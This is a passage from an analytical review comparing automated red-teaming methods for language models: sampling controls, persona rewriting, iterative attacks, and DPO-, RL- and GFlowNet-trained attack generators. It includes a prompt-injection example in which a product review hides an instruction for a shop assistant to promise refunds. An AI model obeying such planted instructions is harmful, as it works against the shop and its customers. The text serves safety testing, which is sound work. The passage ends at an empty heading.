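When there are several references, their order may also matter, because a language model doesn't use all parts of a long input equally well. If the last examples have the most influence, the model might avoid their topics but return to earlier ones. The shop could shuffle the references for each proposal so that no single order biases the whole set. SER doesn't have this problem because it uses only one reference.

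Copying is a risk even with one reference. A model's continuation tends to resemble the text before it, so an example of what to avoid may work as an example to follow. In the five-topic example, if the attack model kept the reference's topic 30% of the time, kettles would make up 36% of the second half, compared with 30% without copying. That is still below the 50% of plain sampling, because copying only moves the topic mix back towards that of the references. Copied wording does more harm on difficult policies. If the first half yields only ten successes, each serves as a reference about 1,000 times, and the second half could contain thousands of near-copies. The rule against duplicates would remove many of them, but only after the target had answered each one five times.

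### Imitation instead of avoidance

Earlier methods showed the attack model successful prompts so that it would write more like them. Perez and colleagues' few-shot method did this in 2022. *FLIRT* (2023) made the process continuous by using feedback on new prompts to choose which examples the attack model receives next.

Imitation should keep the success rate high, because the examples show what works, but it can narrow the range of topics. Suppose the list holds five examples, and each new success takes its topic from one of them and replaces another at random. All five will eventually concern the same topic by chance, even if every topic works equally well. An updating rule can prevent this by rewarding variety as well as success. SER's instruction to differ from the examples makes this collapse unlikely, but it gives up some of the benefit of knowing what works.

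*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) combines imitation with a way to keep prompts varied. The method keeps an archive of prompts sorted by category and creates new ones by altering those already in it. The shop could sort its archive by product and by the customer's reason for complaining, so ten products and ten reasons would give 100 slots. It could then turn a good kettle message into one about a coat without pushing other messages out of the archive. Empty slots would also show the shop what it had not yet tested, which SER doesn't do. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, and Hu and colleagues count Rainbow Teaming among the methods that rely on human-designed strategies.

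### Conditioning on a plan

A tester can give the attack model a plan to carry out instead of a text to avoid. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) compares two ways of writing such plans against simply repeating the prompt. In the outline method, a model writes all the plans in one go. Each plan is a list of four to six keywords, and no two plans may share more than one keyword. The model sees the earlier plans as it writes each new one, but plans are so short that the history stays manageable. In the keyword method, the model names four dimensions on which answers could differ and eight values for each, and a program picks combinations that differ as much as possible.

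The tests used ordinary writing tasks, with 20 answers to each prompt. The table gives the results for the small model Qwen3-4B on questions from NOVELTYBENCH, and also includes a method that has the model write a random string first. GPT-5.3-Chat rated diversity and quality from 1 to 10, and NOVELTYBENCH's equivalence classifier counted distinct answers.

| Method | Rated diversity | Distinct answers out of 20 | Rated quality |
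|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt each time | 2.44 | 10.96 | 6.72 |
| Random string | 2.13 | 6.03 | 6.36 |
| Keywords | 5.01 | 13.21 | 7.40 |
| Outlines | 5.00 | 13.85 | 7.09 |

Plans doubled the rated diversity but raised the number of distinct answers by only 21% to 26%. On DeepSeek-V3.2, outlines barely raised the number (18.04, compared with 17.87 for plain repetition), while plain repetition at a higher temperature reached 19.28. One likely reason is that many of the plans vary tone, format and perspective, which affect a rater's score but should have little effect on the classifier. The shop's plans should therefore specify things like the product, the problem and the time since purchase, because putting a refund request in bullet points doesn't make it a new topic.

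Zhang, Xin and Zhong also measure how much of the variety in the plans reaches the answers. Their transmission score is

T = I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X),

where X is the task, Z is the plan and Y is the answer. H(Z | X) is the entropy of the plans, a measure of how varied they are, and I(Y; Z | X) is the amount of information an answer carries about its plan. The score is 1 if the answer always reveals the plan and 0 if the plan has no effect. On a set of everyday questions to chatbots, Qwen3-4B scored 0.552 with outlines, 0.464 with keywords and 0.003 with random strings.

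These scores are useful for ranking the methods, but they aren't true fractions, because each one is bits per token of the answer divided by bits per token of the plan. Taken literally, the figures for outlines would mean that a 200-token answer carries about 350 bits of information about a 20-token plan that contains only about 63 bits.

The same formula shows why a single reference gives weak control. In the five-topic example, a plan that names the topic would score 1 if the model always followed it. An SER reference scores about 0.26, because it rules out one topic and leaves the choice among the other four to the model.

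Plans would also suit large runs. Four dimensions with eight values each give 4,096 combinations, so a run of 20,000 proposals could use each about five times without a long history. But none of these studies tested whether such plans preserve the success rate in red teaming. A plan might assign the attack model a topic on which the target never fails, although SER has the same problem when a common topic never works.

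### Policies without a first success

SER can't start until a proposal has succeeded, because before then it has no successes to show the attack model. If one proposal in 10,000 would succeed on a policy, there is a 37% chance that the first half contains no success. SER is therefore least useful on the policies where the tester most needs new ideas. A simple remedy would be to use near misses as references, such as proposals with three or four unsafe answers out of five. If there are no near misses, any earlier proposal would do, since Zhou and colleagues increased variety by showing earlier test cases whether or not they had worked.

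The judge's mistakes also carry over into the second half. Reviewers found no violation behind 22 of the 140 successes they checked, so about one reference in six may be a false alarm. Some of these may be incoherent, and asking for "a different topic" gives little guidance when the reference has no clear topic. If the judge misses violations on some topic, prompts about it never become references, and the attack model gets no instruction to avoid it.

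Topics the attack model rarely writes about are harder to add, because both halves depend on what the same model tends to write. If it almost never writes about gift cards, asking for something other than kettles is unlikely to change that. A second attack model might help if it misses different topics. When Shur-Ofry and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.0 and asked for diverse perspectives at the end of the prompt, each model named an average of 13.3 different historical figures in 30 answers, and the six models together named 37 in 180. Part of that increase comes from having six times as many answers. The shop could find missing topics more directly in its own complaints records and give the attack model a subject from those.

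## What do the two methods gain, and what do they cost?

Hu and colleagues compared plain sampling with classifier-free guidance (CFG), with seen-example reference (SER), and with both together. Gemma 3 27B again wrote 20,000 proposals per policy for Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The attack success rate (ASR) below is the average share of proposals that drew unsafe answers all five times.

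| Method | Coverage | Average ASR | Diversity (topics per policy) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 64.3% (9 policies) | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| CFG, α = 0.1 | 64.3% (9) | 18.9% | 188.8 | 0.483 |
| CFG, α = 0.2 | 57.1% (8) | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| SER | 57.1% (8) | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| CFG, α = 0.1, with SER | 50.0% (7) | 15.2% | 215.5 | 0.480 |

Guidance raised fidelity and SER raised diversity, as intended. But both lowered the ASR, and no version covered more policies than plain sampling.

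### The price of each gain

The next table shows the changes relative to plain sampling. The last column gives the number of proposals a tester would need to get 1,000 successes on a policy with the average ASR, which is about 4,700 for plain sampling.

| Method | ASR | Diversity | Fidelity | Proposals per 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG, α = 0.1 | −10% | −4% | +1.7% | 5,300 |
| CFG, α = 0.2 | −40% | −10% | +4.8% | 7,900 |
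| SER | −23% | +15% | −0.2% | 6,100 |
| CFG, α = 0.1, with SER | −28% | +10% | +1.1% | 6,600 |

In their January preprint, Hu and colleagues wrote that the gains come with "minor reductions" in coverage and ASR. The version published in July has the same figures but says only that the two controls typically reduce both. That wording is fairer, because losing 40% of the successes and falling from nine covered policies to seven are not minor reductions.

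On these figures, guidance adds little realism for the ASR it loses. At α = 0.2, it lowers the prompts' perplexity from about 2.1 times that of real users' messages to about 2.0 times, which closes only 4% of the gap between the plain fidelity score and 1. The trade-off also worsens as α rises. Each 0.01 gain in fidelity lowered ASR by 2.75 percentage points between no guidance and α = 0.1, and by 4.2 points between 0.1 and 0.2. A shop that wants to estimate how often its assistant promises refunds in live use would gain very little realism from guidance.

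The 40% loss may look worse than it is, however, because the five-out-of-five rule magnifies small changes. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer with probability p, it passes with probability p⁵, so a 10% fall in p cuts the pass rate by about 40%. Guidance might therefore have made every prompt slightly less reliable, or it might have made two prompts in five ineffective without affecting the others. Hu and colleagues could distinguish these cases using the scores from 0 to 5 that they collected for every proposal, but they report only the share that scored 5.

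SER offers a better trade-off. A developer who needs a fixed number of varied prompts for safety training can get about 15% more topics by testing about 29% more proposals. The benefit is less clear for a tester who keeps every success, because plain sampling finds more of them. If every policy had the average ASR and the number of topics grew with the square root of the number of prompts, plain sampling's 4,220 successes per policy would contain about 403 topics and SER's 3,260 about 407. If the number of topics grew more slowly, SER would keep more of its lead. The published score doesn't measure the number of topics across all successes, because it counts topics among at most 1,000 of them.

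### Using both controls together

Guidance and SER seem to work almost independently. If their separate effects multiplied, the combination would have an ASR of 14.6%, a diversity of 216.9 and a fidelity of 0.482. The measured values are 15.2%, 215.5 and 0.480.

Coverage did not fall in proportion to average ASR. The combination lost two policies while its average ASR fell by 28%, whereas guidance at α = 0.2 lost only one while its average fell by 40%. If each method had cut every policy's ASR by the same proportion, the 40% cut would have pushed at least as many policies below the 10% threshold as the 28% cut. At least one of the methods must therefore reduce ASR much more on some policies than on others.

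SER is the more likely cause, since it can fill a run with near-copies on policies that have few successes. This is a guess, because Hu and colleagues don't report each policy's ASR with the controls on. The problem matters to a tester whose hardest policies are also the most important, since it wouldn't show in the average.

### Pareto trade-offs

Hu and colleagues describe the controls as a way to navigate Pareto trade-offs. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so a tester would have no reason to choose a dominated method. The remaining methods form the Pareto front, where switching to a method that does better on one measure means doing worse on another.

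No row of the results beats another on all four measures. Plain sampling has the highest ASR, guidance at α = 0.2 has the highest fidelity, and SER has the highest diversity. Guidance at α = 0.1 has the second-highest fidelity and beats guidance at α = 0.2 on the other three measures. The combination of guidance and SER has the lowest coverage, but higher fidelity than SER alone and higher diversity than the three rows without SER.

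This is a weak result, because almost any table this size would produce it. If four unrelated measures each ranked five methods at random, about four of the five would be undominated on average. The undominated methods also aren't the best possible, since a fine-tuned generator in the same paper beats all five methods on every measure.

Leaving out coverage and ASR makes the comparison more useful, because a tester with computation to spare may not care how many proposals fail, as long as enough succeed. On diversity and fidelity alone, the combination dominates plain sampling, with 215.5 topics to 196.1 and a fidelity of 0.480 to 0.475. The other four methods are all undominated. If the scores were random, an average of 2.3 methods would be undominated on two measures, so four is some evidence of a real conflict between varied topics and user-like wording. Most of that conflict comes from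 guidance, since SER lowered fidelity by only 0.001, from 0.475 to 0.474. Without that drop, SER alone would also have dominated plain sampling.

### How much the table can support

Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it isn't clear which of these differences would appear again in a second run. The falls in ASR almost certainly would. Each row is based on 280,000 proposals, and if these were independent, the standard error of the average ASR would be about 0.1 percentage points, while the smallest fall is 2.2 points. But a difference of 0.001 in fidelity could come from rounding, and a change of one policy in coverage could come from a single policy close to the threshold.

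Guidance may not make the prompts any less varied. At α = 0.2 it reduced the number of topics by 20.2 per policy, or 283 over all 14, but this could be a side effect of having fewer successes to count. The nine policies that plain sampling covers each have more than 2,000 successes, so they would still supply the full sample of 1,000 after a 40% cut, but the other five may not. Suppose one of those five has 800 successes on 200 topics, and guidance removes 40% of the successes without changing the mix. If most of the topics are single outliers, up to 80 of them would disappear. An average loss of 57 topics on each of the five policies would be enough to explain the whole fall.

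The SER rows are also hard to interpret because SER changes only the second half of the proposals, and Hu and colleagues don't say whether the reported figures pool the two halves. If they do, and the first half succeeded at the usual 21.1%, the second half must have succeeded at 11.5% to give the reported average of 16.3%. Showing a reference would then have cut their success rate by 45%, more than guidance did at α = 0.2.

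The same calculation for the combination also gives 11.5%, assuming that guidance applied to both halves and that the first half succeeded at 18.9%. Light guidance would then not have lowered the success rate any further when the attack model had a reference. The match may be a coincidence, but it could be checked against separate figures for the two halves, which would be easy to publish.

Pooling would also dilute SER's benefit. At those rates, about 65% of the successes in an SER run come from the plain half, so SER would have had no influence on roughly 650 prompts in a random sample of 1,000. The referenced prompts might therefore be considerably more varied than the figure of 225.3 topics suggests. If the 16.3% describes only the second half, however, the whole run succeeded at about 18.7%, and the loss is smaller than it seems.

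### Only one target

Hu and colleagues tested two values of α, 0.1 and 0.2, and one version of SER, all on Llama 3.1 8B. Two values can show that the losses from guidance grow with α, but not whether the losses are small below 0.1 or whether results collapse suddenly above 0.2. SER also has a setting that could be varied, the share of proposals that receive a reference, but Hu and colleagues kept it at one half.

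They did test plain sampling on other targets, and the results vary widely. On the written policies, average ASR ranged from 19.8% of proposals for Llama 3.1 70B to 29.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and coverage ranged from 9 to 11 policies. Results varied much more among newer reasoning models on HarmBench, where a behaviour counts as a success if at least one of 30 prompts worked. Success rates ranged from 14.0% of behaviours for GPT-5 with low reasoning effort to 95.5% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 64.0% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 70.5%. They report no results for guidance or SER on any of these models.

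The loss from steering could differ greatly between such targets. Suppose that each of the 30 prompts for a behaviour has the same chance of success, and that steering cuts this chance by 40%. On an easy target, a fall from 20% to 12% per prompt would lower the chance of at least one success only from 99.9% to 97.8%. On a target where each prompt works 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success would fall from 14.0% to 8.6%, so steering would miss almost two fifths of the failures that unsteered prompts would find. The loss per prompt might also differ between targets, since a more cautious target might respond differently to a few changed words.

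### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Hu and colleagues argue that the objectives can conflict when the budget is fixed and targets become harder to break. If only a few approaches work reliably, a tester gets the most successes by repeating them, because anything else is more likely to fail. Pushing for more successes or more variety can also produce phrasing that real users wouldn't choose.

*CoFiBreak* (2026) describes a similar pattern among existing multi-turn attack methods. One that was optimised for success alone had low diversity, and the most diverse one had low success. But the pattern isn't strict, since some methods that only prompt the attack model succeeded more often than the most diverse one and still had moderate diversity.

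The argument holds if the attack model already concentrates on what works best. Suppose half of the shop's test messages concern broken kettles and the rest concern four other topics. If kettle messages succeed 40% of the time and the others 10%, spreading the messages evenly over the five topics cuts the success rate from 25% to 16%. But if kettle messages succeed only 5% of the time and the others 20%, the same change raises the rate from 12.5% to 17%. Plain sampling draws topics in whatever proportions the attack model tends to produce, without any information about the target's weaknesses. It may therefore be far from the best achievable trade-off, which leaves room to improve success and diversity together.

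Work on trained generators offers some support for this. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a term that encouraged diversity slightly lowered success in the domains used for training, but raised both diversity and success in new domains. With some other settings, adding it made training collapse.

### Personas as counter-evidence

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) found gains in both success and diversity without training the attack model. They started from RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming that rewrites existing prompts according to a risk category and a style. They added a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and asked the attack model to rewrite each prompt as that person would. For the shop, the persona might be a retired teacher who bought a kettle as a present.

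Deng and colleagues used two kinds of persona, experts in red teaming and ordinary users. Some personas were fixed, and a language model generated others to suit the prompt. The model writes a new persona, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the new and current personas each fit the prompt. The program keeps the persona with the higher score. If they tie, it keeps the new one, which helps to prevent a single persona from being used too often.

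The experiment had nine conditions: RainbowPlus alone, RainbowPlus with each of four fixed personas, RainbowPlus with each of two kinds of generated persona, and each of those two kinds without RainbowPlus's own instructions. Each condition ran against six targets and used the same selection of up to 150 starting prompts from HarmBench. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and judged the replies. In the table, the percentage is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe reply, and the second number is a diversity score based on how few words the prompts share.

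| Target | RainbowPlus | With generated experts | With generated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11%, 0.61 | 23%, 0.62 | 15%, 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15%, 0.60 | 24%, 0.69 | 19%, 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19%, 0.55 | 28%, 0.62 | 19%, 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10%, 0.62 | 15%, 0.61 | 11%, 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19%, 0.61 | 19%, 0.65 | 17%, 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18%, 0.58 | 25%, 0.61 | 15%, 0.60 |
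| Mean | 15.3%, 0.592 | 22.3%, 0.632 | 16.0%, 0.670 |

Generated experts raised both success and diversity on four of the six targets. The exceptions were Qwen 2.5 72B, where diversity fell slightly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where success didn't change. Generated users raised both on three targets, but one of these gains, from 10% to 11% on Qwen 2.5 72B, could easily be chance. On average, experts raised success by 46% and diversity by 7%, while users raised success by 5% and diversity by 13%.

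The two fixed expert personas traded diversity for success, as Hu and colleagues would expect. Both raised success on every target, and one reached the highest mean success of any condition, 25.7%. But one lowered diversity on all six targets and the other on five, because prompts written for the same persona share vocabulary. The loss is larger than it appears in the paper's summary, which gives their mean diversity as 0.553 and 0.580, while the results for the individual targets average about 0.50 and 0.54.

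The diversity of prompts from generated personas also depended on RainbowPlus's own categories and styles. Without those categories and styles, mean diversity fell to 0.510 for expert personas and 0.535 for user personas, both below the baseline. With generated user personas alone, diversity was only 0.10 on Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.09 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Personas seem to work much better when added to a system that already forces variety than when they are the only source of it.

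The diversity gains are less secure than the gains in success. A measure based on shared words gives a higher diversity score when a persona brings its own vocabulary, even if the underlying request stays the same. Deng and colleagues also used two embedding-based measures. These take how each successful prompt differs from either its starting prompt or the nearest failed prompt, and measure how much those differences vary. Generated experts raised these scores by only about 1%, and generated users by 4% to 6%. Hu and colleagues' topic count might show a larger or smaller effect, but nobody has applied it to these prompts.

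Deng and colleagues didn't measure fidelity, so their results also don't show that personas avoid the conflict with it. In their study with 11 practitioners, two described persona-based prompts as more natural and conversational than those from fixed categories. Another said most of them sounded like an outsider describing a group. Hu and colleagues' argument requires comparing methods at the same total budget, but the success rates leave out the extra model calls for writing and scoring personas.

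Still, PersonaTeaming shows that changing an attack model's input doesn't have to reduce success. SER only gives the model things to avoid, whereas a persona chosen to fit the prompt gives it new material. The retired teacher persona, for example, supplies a reason for the purchase, a writing style and perhaps a problem the shop hadn't anticipated.

The study also shows that results from a single target can mislead. An earlier paper with the same main title, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested only GPT-4o, with 2,000 prompts per condition, and found that every persona added to RainbowPlus raised the success rate. When the later study added five more targets, one of the fixed user personas raised success on only one of them and lowered it on the other four. Hu and colleagues also tested guidance and SER on only one target, so even the direction of some effects could change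 on another model.

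## Do trained or iterative generators do better?

Iterative methods and trained generators are alternatives to classifier-free guidance and seen-example reference for getting better prompts. Iterative methods have the attack model revise each prompt after reading the target's reply, while trained generators learn from prompts that have already worked. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, plain parallel sampling beat two iterative methods, and a fine-tuned generator beat plain sampling on every measure, though both results come with conditions.

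### Revising one prompt or sampling many

The two iterative methods were PAIR, in which the attack model rewrites a prompt after each failure, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which also refines its prompts over several rounds. Hu and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B as the attack model for all three methods and kept each method's own instructions. They compared the methods first with equal numbers of attack-model queries, then with equal numbers of tokens, counting an output token as three input tokens. The table shows the share of HarmBench behaviours that each method elicited.

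| Method | Budget matched by | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | Either | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| PAIR | Queries | 56.5% | 28.0% |
| PAIR | Tokens | 39.0% | 22.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Queries | 91.0% | 37.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Tokens | 86.5% | 37.0% |

PAIR probably does worse than parallel sampling at equal token counts because its attack model rereads the growing history every round. Suppose each attempt takes 300 tokens to write, and each round adds 400 tokens of messages and replies to the history. Over 20 rounds, the attack model rereads 76,000 tokens, while the 6,000 tokens it writes count as 18,000. Parallel sampling could make about five times as many attempts for the same total.

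Hu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, using the attack model that had worked best for their own method. They say the advantage holds for most attack models, but they give figures with matched budgets only for Gemma. The choice of attack model clearly matters, because in a test without matched budgets, their method fell to 82.0% on GPT-4o and 30.5% on Claude when Vicuna 13B wrote the prompts.

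The budget may also leave out much of the computation. The query count includes only calls to the attack model. In the main HarmBench experiment, the surrogates generated 10,000 replies per behaviour before any prompt was sent to the target, while PAIR has no such screening stage. The paper doesn't specify whether the token count includes the surrogates' replies.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found the opposite in *GPT-Red* when they counted calls to the target. They had a prompted, untrained attack model try to make a GPT-5-series model break a developer instruction. For the same number of calls, revising one attempt succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the gap widened as calls increased.

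The two results are compatible if the best method depends on how many queries each model allows. When only a few calls to the target are possible, each reply should inform the next attempt. But if a surrogate model can answer thousands of candidate prompts, sampling needs few calls to the target, provided that the prompts transfer. Hu and colleagues found that 61% to 89% of the prompts that worked on one model also worked on another. However, the two studies also used different attack models and tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

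### Training on pairs of prompts

Hu and colleagues fine-tune Gemma 3 27B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. They pair a prompt that scored five out of five with one that scored three or less. Training then reduces the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the better prompt, y⁻ is the worse one, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in the probabilities counts. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of a message that drew five refund promises and halves the probability of one that drew none. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

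This formula doesn't reward variety or natural wording, so Hu and colleagues pursue both through their choice of pairs. For diversity, they cut 5,000 pairs per policy to 2,000. A program finds the two successful prompts with the most similar embeddings, removes the one that has closer neighbours elsewhere in the set, and repeats. If 3,000 of the shop's 5,000 successful prompts were about broken kettles, the program would probably delete mostly those.

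For fidelity, they add pairs in which both prompts succeeded. The preferred prompt has low perplexity under the model of real users' messages, and the other has high perplexity. Since both prompts succeeded, the generator mainly learns about wording from the pair.

| Generator | Coverage | Average ASR | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 64.3% (9 policies) | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
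| Trained for success alone | 92.9% (13) | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained without near-duplicates | 85.7% (12) | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success, with 1,000 fidelity pairs | 85.7% (12) | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Mixed recipe: no near-duplicates, with fidelity pairs | 85.7% (12) | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone nearly tripled the ASR, but diversity and fidelity were lower than with plain prompting. The mixed recipe beat plain prompting on all four measures, with 64% more topics and 6.5% higher fidelity. More successes alone can't explain the extra topics, because the generator trained only for success had even more successes but found fewer topics.

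The evidence for the fidelity gain is weaker because Hu and colleagues selected the fidelity pairs with the same fine-tuned GPT-2 that computes the score. Guidance, by contrast, used a different network for steering. Even with the advantage of training on pairs selected by the scoring model, the mixed recipe produces prompts with about twice the perplexity of real users' messages.

DPO also trains the generator to imitate every prompt that the judge wrongly counted as a success, so false successes may be more common after training. Hu and colleagues don't report a separate human check of the trained generator. Still, judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain in ASR. If 84.3% of plain prompting's successes are genuine, as in the sample that reviewers checked, its true ASR is about 17.8%. About 63% of the mixed recipe's successes would have to be false to bring its ASR down from 48.4%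 to that level.

### Policies the generator never saw

To test transfer, Hu and colleagues trained only on the nine policies that plain prompting had covered and left out the other five, which include privacy and elections. ASR rose by a factor of two to four on both groups of policies. The generator trained for success alone covered 13 policies, so it must have covered at least four of the five left out.

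ASR on the unseen policies began to fall beyond 3,000 examples per policy, which suggests that the generator was learning details of the nine training policies. Hu and colleagues therefore used 2,000. They chose this number partly from results on the unseen policies, which slightly inflates those results but can hardly explain a doubling.

The unseen policies still resemble the training ones, since they come from the same list and are tested with the same target and judge. A generator trained on the shop's rules about refunds and store credit might transfer well to a rule about replacements, because it has learned how this assistant responds to pressure. It might do much worse on another shop's assistant, or on a rule about disclosing customers' addresses.

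### When the target learns too

A developer who finds successful prompts will usually train the target to refuse them. Hu and colleagues simulated this over two rounds of safety training, with round 0 as the starting point.

| Round | ASR, plain prompting | ASR, fine-tuned generator | Topics, plain prompting | Topics, fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 48.4% | 196.1 | 321.0 |
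| 1 | 17.5% | 42.1% | 182.3 | 302.3 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.4% | 165.3 | 306.3 |

Plain prompting lost 35% of its ASR, and the fine-tuned generator lost 19%. But the test favours the fine-tuned generator in two ways. Hu and colleagues retrained it each round on new results from the updated target, while the plain generator stayed the same. They also say the target's training prompts came from the plain generator, so the target was trained against that generator's style.

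The experiment therefore shows that a generator that adapts holds up better than one that doesn't, but not how long a trained generator stays effective without retraining. Testing the round 0 generator unchanged in rounds 1 and 2 would measure this. Hu and colleagues also didn't test seen-example reference, which would be another useful comparison because it adapts without training when its references come from the newest target.

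Kwon and colleagues tested generators without retraining them, on much smaller models. One of their generators, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded with 91.7% of its prompts. After they trained the target to refuse prompts from a different generator, that rate fell to 0.03%. In the same test, the success rate of their own generator fell from 92.6% to 22.5%. A trained generator can therefore lose almost all of its success rate after one update to the target, and the loss depends greatly on how varied its prompts are.

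### Reinforcement learning and GFlowNets

Reinforcement learning rewards the attack model for each harmful reply it draws. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective as the expected harmfulness score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model's language. According to the paper, most such algorithms put nearly all the probability on the highest-reward prompts and often end up generating a single prompt, a problem called mode collapse. Perez and colleagues saw a milder form in 2022, when most of their trained model's questions shared one word.

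Lee and colleagues instead trained the attack model as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which is meant to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose the shop has only three possible messages, about a kettle, a parcel and a coat, which get a refund promise 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. A model that only maximises success sends the kettle message every time and succeeds 90% of the time. A GFlowNet keeps all three topics, sending the messages 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time, but its success rate falls to 70%.

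The difficulty is that these probabilities depend on the total reward of all possible prompts, Z, which is 1.8 in the example but impossible to compute for real text. The method has to learn an estimate of Z along with everything else by reducing

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where R(x) is the reward for prompt x. Lee and colleagues also found it hard to balance harmfulness against natural language in the reward. They therefore added a second stage, in which they restarted from the original model and trained it to imitate the good prompts collected in the first. This took less than 5% of the total training time.

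Kwon and colleagues blame the estimate of Z for much of the instability in GFlowNet training. Their Stable-GFlowNet compares prompts in pairs, so that Z cancels:

[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

In the example, the kettle message should be 1.5 times as likely as the parcel message, whatever Z is. They also ignore pairs whose rewards are too close to distinguish from noise. The next table gives their results for 1,024 prompts from each generator. A prompt counts as successful if its average harmfulness score over five replies is above 0.5, so these success rates aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues.

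| Generator | ASR | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a reward for novelty | 36.8% | 4 |
| DPO | 0.5% | 5 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Prompting baseline (labelled ICL) | 2.5% | 21 |

PPO's 939 successes contain only three distinct attacks. The prompting baseline rarely succeeds, but its roughly 26 successes contain 21 distinct attacks. Stable-GFlowNet finds far more distinct attacks than prompting does from the same number of prompts.

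DPO did poorly in Kwon and colleagues' experiments but well in Hu and colleagues', probably because they started with different attack models. Kwon and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues began with one 18 times larger, and a fifth of its proposals already succeeded. DPO can only learn from the successes it receives. Kwon and colleagues add that DPO tends to concentrate on a few high-reward outputs because it ranks prompts without aiming for any particular probability. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the prompts covered fewer topics when they trained for success alone.

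Training can also lead a generator to produce gibberish. The classifier in Kwon and colleagues' study gave gibberish a moderate harmfulness score, and without a limit on odd wording, neither the old nor the new GFlowNet objective found any successful attacks. To fix this, they check only the few least likely words in each prompt and set the reward to zero if these are too improbable. This rules out garbled text without pushing every prompt towards average wording, and a tester might want a fidelity filter to do the same.

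### Training against many targets

GPT-Red is a much larger experiment in reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red's main task is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. For the shop, this might be a product review containing an instruction for the assistant to promise the reviewer a refund.

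The attack model earns a reward when the target follows such an instruction, and the target earns one when it ignores the instruction and finishes its real task. Both learn at the same time. In early runs with one target, the attack model often ended up producing only a narrow class of attacks. Adding several targets with different weaknesses helped, because no single approach worked on all of them. When the researchers trained against nine fixed targets, attacks written for one often failed on others.

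With the same tools, GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier of ten internal tasks. GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This is a fairly direct comparison of prompting with training, since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5. It suggests that training matters most on well-defended targets, where guidance and seen-example reference also have the fewest successes to lose.

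The evidence about diversity is weaker. Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's diversity by reading its attacks and don't report a diversity score. GPT-Red also had less training on prompts that ask for forbidden content, the kind that Jailbreak-Zero writes.

### Rewording that passes for variety

Rewarding diversity directly may not prevent collapse either. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied RL-Hammer and PISmith, two reinforcement-learning methods for prompt injection that both encourage some variety. The attack models could satisfy this by changing their wording or adding unrelated text while using the same few strategies.

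To measure strategies instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on another. PIPETTE, which gives a successful attack a larger reward when the strategies already on its list explain that attack poorly, reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

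They also tested whether a more successful attack model produces better training data. Against the target Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the target still failed on 47.5% of test tasks under the strongest of three new attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons.

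The evidence is limited because there were only 40 test tasks. The methods differ by eight failures (19 against 11) in one comparison, and by only one or two tasks in the other three. The results show that a higher ASR doesn't guarantee better training data, but not that it usually produces worse data.

The finding also makes it unclear how many different approaches Jailbreak-Zero's 321 topics per policy represent, because Hu and colleagues' embeddings mostly reflect what a prompt is about. If the trained generator used the same persuasive approach in prompts about kettles, parcels and coats, they would count as three topics. Seen-example reference has the same limitation because it asks only for a new topic. A developer who trains on such prompts might fix the same weakness repeatedly.

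### What training costs

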